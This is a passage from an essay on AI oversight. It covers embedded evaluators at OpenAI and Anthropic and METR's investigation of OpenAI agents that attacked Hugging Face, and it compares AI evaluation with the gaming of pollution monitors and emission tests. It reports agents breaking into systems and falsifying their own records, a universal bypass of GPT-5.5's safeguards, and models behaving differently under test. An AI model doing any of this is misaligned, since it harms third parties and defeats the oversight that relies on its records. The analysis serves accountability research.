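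METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It had reviewed earlier reports before it got its new access, so these reviews can't be attributed entirely to the embedded arrangement.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was less reassuring. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture and will pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose by displeasing Anthropic than a Gujarati audit firm had by displeasing one textile plant.

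### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research investigate on its premises after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Their findings are the best available example of what access lets outside investigators learn.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of an OpenAI model for the analysis.

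With this material, the team could work out how many agents took part, how they divided the work, and what they were trying to achieve. The team also found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. Someone with only Hugging Face's server logs could have learned that an attack took place, but not what the agents had said to one another beforehand. Testing OpenAI's products from outside would not have revealed those conversations either.

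The team could also check whether OpenAI had left much out. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents whose records were missing, about ten searches should have failed. The team concluded that its records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. This check resembles comparing two incident lists, except that OpenAI supplied both. It could catch a gap in one list, but not an event missing from both.

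OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited it back twice and provided nearly 1,200 records, chosen by a simpler and broader search. It also let the team process ten times as much text per minute as on the first visit. A less cooperative company could have stopped after two days, and the public report would have been much less informative.

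The investigation still left important questions open. Shortly before its visit, METR had outlined the access a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. The team got most of the records and some interviews. It couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and it had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

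The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. It also left out what agents did after 13 July, when they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. These are among the most useful questions for assessing an AI safety rule. Although the report is good evidence about one week, it is weak evidence about how OpenAI manages risk in general.

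The team also relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because nobody could read 1,300 very long records in six days. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The team caught its AI assistants making mistakes and describing the agents too charitably. It noticed no deliberate lies, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any. An evaluator who also used another developer's model could at least compare the two analyses, if the company allowed that model to see the data.

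### The price of being let in

Evaluators who stay outside a company have less access and so learn much less, even when they work for a government. The UK AI Security Institute, which had no commercial tie to OpenAI, tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a way around them that worked universally. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

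Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than outsiders, but they risk losing that access if they are too critical. METR admits this unusually frankly in a footnote to its Hugging Face report. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it hid anything important. But even without a financial stake, it had a reason to be gentle, because it wanted to do this kind of work again.

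METR's record at Anthropic suggests that an evaluator can criticize a company without losing access. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on the risks of automating AI research in an Anthropic report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is only one case, and outsiders can't see which critics a company has decided not to invite.

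The two companies' terms differ considerably. At Anthropic, the METR team has company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in a few categories set beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

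The exception for architecture could matter for compute thresholds. If it covers the number of active parameters, METR would have to estimate training compute from chip-hours instead.

Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator these terms. In the lowest of its three tiers, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers who hear that "independent experts" examined a model therefore need to know which tier the experts were in.

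Each pilot at OpenAI has a narrower task. Apollo Research has six people there for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

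Mowshowitz argues that this falls well short of what Altman promised, and that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The second point matters more for judging compliance, because a pilot could find a dangerous flaw in a model without establishing whether OpenAI had kept a promise to pause.

The limits on talking to employees are another weakness. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to OpenAI employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless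 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, and a company can maintain a false or incomplete report much more easily when no employee will contradict it.

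Apollo did obtain one valuable right, which is to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something or asks for a redaction, Apollo can tell readers how this affects its conclusions, so they at least know where the gaps are. The CFC-11 researchers similarly showed which parts of the world their stations couldn't cover.

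### What the companies fear, and some ways round it

The companies have real reasons to limit access. Some details of safety work would help an attacker, and information about training methods and computing power would help a competitor. An evaluator that works with several developers would also attract thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its infrastructure systematically. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably hesitate to send unreleased weights to such a small organisation.

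Secure rooms address much of the concern about theft, because evaluators work on the developer's premises and machines and take away only their conclusions. METR did this during the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Since this arrangement already works in practice, the risk of theft is a weak reason for refusing access altogether. But the company still decides what evaluators see in the room, unless a law or contract gives them the right to ask for more.

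Researchers who aren't invited need legal protection. A company's terms of use may forbid the tests that would reveal a fault, as one AI startup's proposed licence for a law school did, and the company can close the account of anyone who runs them. The law could stop companies from suing or banning researchers who test in good faith and report dangerous faults privately first. This protection would cost little and would help most with limits on deployment, which outsiders can test with an ordinary account, but it wouldn't help with a model that nobody outside the company can use.

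Employees need protection too. California's SB 53 already protects some staff who take concerns to the authorities. A law could also protect staff who talk to an approved evaluator, so that the evaluator wouldn't have to depend on a list of names from the company.

Public funding would deal with the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their evaluators. Apollo's pilot amounts to two person-years (six people for a third of a year). Even at $500,000 per person-year, that is $1 million before computing costs, which is very little for a company that builds data centres on Stargate's scale. A regulator could collect the money from developers, much as the central fund in Gujarat replaced payments by plants, and then choose the evaluators itself. Donations are the main alternative to company money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but donors can change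 their minds and may have views or investments of their own.

The remaining dispute is about what gets published. A company shouldn't have to publish its model architecture or a security hole it hasn't fixed yet. But if the company alone decides what counts as a secret, it can remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it allowed the team to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100. It would be fairer to define the categories of secrets in advance and let someone who can see the full text, such as a judge or a regulator, decide disputed cases. For security holes, a fixed delay before publication would usually be enough.

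Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike METR's staff, bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose them, limit their questions or dismiss them. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them, and a later management could withdraw that agreement.

A court can also force a company to disclose its records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's Attorney General described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain internal documents that none of the invited evaluators has seen. But litigation is slow and covers only the issues in dispute, so it can't replace regular measurement.

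Whoever does the regular measuring, a second team should occasionally repeat some of it. That team could rerun a random fifth of the evaluator's tests on the same saved copy of the model, in the same secure room. Honest disagreements between the teams would show how uncertain the method is, while errors that consistently favoured the developer would be a reason to stop relying on that evaluator.

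## How does being measured change behaviour?

Even an honest and skilled evaluator will get the wrong answer if a company behaves differently while someone is measuring it. The company may improve in general, which is the rule's purpose. It may improve only where or when someone is measuring. Or it may shift to something nobody measures, as Chinese companies did when they rented chips abroad that they couldn't buy. All three responses can look the same in the regulator's records.

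Being measured can improve behaviour overall. *Informed Enforcement* found that after China installed air pollution monitors, officials took more action against local firms and targeted it better, and total pollution fell. In the United States, some of the improvement occurred only on days when the monitors were running.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses readings from ground monitors to judge whether American counties meet the legal limits on fine particles in the air. Most of these monitors collect particles on filters that staff have to fetch and analyse, so the EPA lets many sites take a reading only every sixth day. It publishes the dates a year ahead.

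Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to check the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. A NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning measures how strongly particles in the air weaken sunlight. Zou compared its readings on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so without the monitoring schedule the readings should not have differed.

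The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the yearly limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. There was no gap when the air had recently been clean, around sites with daily monitoring, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The gap also disappeared where a monitor on the six-day schedule was shut down.

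A gap of 1.6% is small, but the gap is largest when it matters most. If pollution at ground level were 7% higher on the five unmonitored days, the true average over the six-day cycle would be (1 + 5 × 1.07) ÷ 6 = 1.058 times the recorded one. A county that recorded exactly 15 micrograms would then have a true average of 15.9, which is over the limit.

After monitors closed, pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and hardly changed on the others. So polluters had probably been cutting back on monitored days rather than moving their pollution to the next day. Zou thinks local governments helped coordinate this, since they see recent readings and can lose federal road money if the air stays too dirty. Cities were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a warning asking people to drive less and save energy, though that difference amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings.

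Operators can also improve the pollution record without improving the air by switching monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for suspicious gaps and found clusters of monitors with such gaps in 14 metropolitan areas.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Carmakers in the United States must show that their models meet emission limits before selling them, and must test some again once they are in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed for years. The EPA also tested cars in its own laboratory, but only a few dozen a year, and neither its tests nor the carmakers' found a problem, according to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*.

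The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the council hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars sold in America, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them through cities, along motorways and up and down hills.

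One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. On the official driving cycle in a Californian government laboratory, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less.

Software in the cars detected official tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. More laboratory tests by the EPA would therefore not have exposed the difference, however honest its staff were. Investigators needed a measurement that the software would not detect as a test. The project that provided one was also cheap, as West Virginia University (2019) valued it at about $69,000.

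The road tests gave regulators a discrepancy that needed explaining, but they didn't prove cheating. The BMW met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hills, and nobody had accused BMW of using such software when Yacobucci wrote. Volkswagen at first blamed a software fault and offered a voluntary recall. It admitted using the device only in September 2015, after the EPA and California demanded an explanation.

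### Does measurement always decay?

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in Issues in Science and Technology that AI oversight is weakened because developers know what evaluators look for and compete on the results, so they design partly for the tests. This is a version of Goodhart's law, named after an economist who observed in 1975 that people who know how they will be assessed work towards the measure instead of its purpose. A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

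A measure becomes less reliable under this pressure if companies can improve it without improving what it stands for. That is much easier with a safety document than with the concentration of a gas. Nobody could lower the world's concentration of CFC-11 except by emitting less of it, so that measure stayed reliable however much was at stake. Gasser and colleagues' view that every measure decays under enough pressure therefore seems too strong to me.

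### Just below the line

A company can avoid the duties attached to a compute threshold by training its model with slightly less compute. A sign of this is bunching, where unusually many models fall just below the threshold and unusually few fall just above it.

There is clear evidence of bunching in cars. Japan's fuel economy rules get less strict in steps as cars get heavier, so a carmaker can face an easier target by adding a little weight. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that cars got heavier in response, which complied with the rules but worked against their purpose. In an earlier draft, they estimated that 10% of vehicles were bunched at the weight steps.

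To test for bunching, researchers sort cases into narrow bands and fit a smooth curve to the bands far from the threshold. The curve estimates how many cases each band would hold if the threshold didn't exist. Suppose the estimate is ten models in the band just below the threshold and ten in the band just above, but the true counts are 16 and 4. The surplus of six below the threshold and shortfall of six above would suggest that developers had kept six models below it.

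Some clusters have causes other than the rule. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), which looks for bunching in Colombian public contracts, has to account for people's preference for round numbers, because 28% of the contracts are valued in whole millions of pesos. The contract thresholds differ between public bodies and between years, so a cluster caused by the rule should move with the threshold, while one caused by rounding should not. For AI, a cluster just below 10^25 FLOP would be more convincing evidence of the rule's effect if it appeared only after the EU had proposed that number.

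Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI models, and it would be hard to do well today because there are so few large models. Epoch AI found only 33 above the EU line in mid-2025. If the curve implied three models in the band just below the line, chance would put six or more there about 8% of the time. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) warns that a common method can also give false certainty when cases are rare. If there are no cases at the line, the method gives a margin of error of zero, as though the researcher had proved that nobody responds to the rule.

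The compute figures are a bigger obstacle. Estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so models tightly clustered at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would appear spread between about 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Developers' own figures would be more accurate, but developers have to notify the European Commission only of models that cross the threshold, so the Commission's files would not show a cluster below it.

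Even a clear cluster in the reported figures might not be a cluster in real training runs. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) uses a computer simulation of 80 firms to separate what firms do from what the regulator measures. When the simulated rule became clearer and easier to check, the share of firms that appeared to be just inside the limit rose from 28% to 40%, but the share that really were there rose only from 37% to 41%. Most of the apparent change came from better measurement. The simulation is not evidence about how real companies behave, but a researcher who sees AI developers bunching after reporting improves could likewise mistake better measurement for a change in behaviour.

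Bunching below the threshold also isn't always bad. If a developer stays under it by training a smaller, less dangerous model, the rule has reduced risk, though not in the way intended. If the developer makes up the lost ability by distilling a larger model or using more compute per question, it has only switched to methods the threshold doesn't count. Researchers could tell these cases apart by testing whether models just below the threshold are more capable than their training compute would suggest.

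### Longer documents

Companies can raise a disclosure score by writing more, even if they do nothing more for safety. One sign of this would be scores that rise while a separate measure of safety, such as the share of outside testers' forbidden requests that models answer, stays flat. Another would be companies disclosing more on topics that count towards the score but not on similar topics that don't. As with the air monitors, researchers could also look at timing, by checking whether companies publish documents shortly before the yearly scoring and then stop updating them.

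The transparency index and Zhu's study of safety frameworks both looked only at what companies disclosed, so neither can show that companies' practices stay the same when their documents get longer. The index's average score fell, which isn't what one would expect if companies had learned to tailor their disclosures to it, but its questions had also changed. Zhu counted separate commitments instead of pages, which helps distinguish stronger promises from longer ones.

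### When does cheating pay?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a developer can save $50 million by skipping a required safety test, and the fine is $1 billion. If the regulator catches one such case in 50, the expected fine is $20 million, so skipping the test pays even though the fine is 20 times the saving. To deter the developer, the regulator could raise the fine above $2.5 billion, or keep the fine at $1 billion and catch more than one case in 20. If it caught one in five, a fine of just over $250 million would be enough.

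California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation of SB 53. If breaking the law saved the developer $50 million, the fine wouldn't outweigh the saving even if detection were certain, unless the state could count more than 50 violations.

Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. That is about $7,300 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars, not counting other settlements worth billions. But if the company had put its chance of being caught at 5%, the expected penalty would have been only about $360 a car. Earlier cases hadn't deterred it. The EPA had been accusing manufacturers of using defeat devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973, and Honda had paid $267 million in 1998.

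The formula leaves out a lot. Managers act on the chance of detection they believe in, which may be wrong. The chance also accumulates, so 5% a year becomes about 30% over seven years. The managers who gain from cheating may have left by the time the company pays, and a small company can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns. Customers and lawsuits may add to the penalty. Many people also obey rules because they think they should.

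Very large fines have a cost of their own, because they make companies afraid to report honest mistakes. And no fine undoes a catastrophe.

The formula also doesn't apply to legal avoidance. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP has broken no rule, so it faces no penalty however closely anyone watches, and only a better rule can change that.

### Remedies and what they cost

People can't prepare for a measurement if they don't know when it will happen. Zou considers random monitoring days but sees practical problems. Staff need notice to prepare the filters, and local governments may tell polluters the dates if officials draw up a random calendar in advance. More frequent monitoring is simpler. Around sites that took readings every third day, the pollution gap was under 0.3% and could have been zero. By the EPA's 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and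 $41,000 with daily monitoring. Switching all 600 or so six-day sites to daily readings would therefore add about $12 million a year to the network's $48 million cost.

Someone inspecting an AI developer could pick at random which week's training logs or which incident files to read. The developer would have to keep all of them in order, and the inspector would need access at short notice, which embedded evaluators may already have. But random timing helps only if the developer can't detect the test itself. Volkswagen's software would have detected a surprise laboratory test as easily as a scheduled one.

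Investigators need sources with different weaknesses. Gasser and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror was the wrong shape but passed its tests before launch because the test instruments were badly calibrated and nobody made an effective independent check. For AI, an investigator could compare a declared training run with the cloud provider's bills. Most of the work is in the follow-up, because different kinds of sources often disagree for innocent reasons and someone has to find out why. A regulator with few staff may do better to use two sources rather than six, so that it can investigate them properly.

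Regulators can also change the indicators. Gasser and colleagues propose that every major evaluation scheme should expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it was meant to. They suggest watching for scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading systems that become hard to tell apart, and gains on tests without gains in real use. But new questions make trends hard to read, so it would help to keep a fixed core and replace the rest each year. Evaluators can also keep questions secret until the test, which governments can't fairly do with legal duties.

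Checking outcomes as well as paperwork makes it less useful to look good on paper. In He's simulation, one set of rules combined random variation in audits with a check on harm, without changing the expected number of audits. Removing the check on harm raised the harm score from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random variation raised it only to 0.179. The simulated regulator could observe harm, though only roughly and late. Real regulators often can't do this with AI, because harm can be hard to trace to a model. Companies can also make outcomes look better by not reporting incidents, so incident counts need independent checks.
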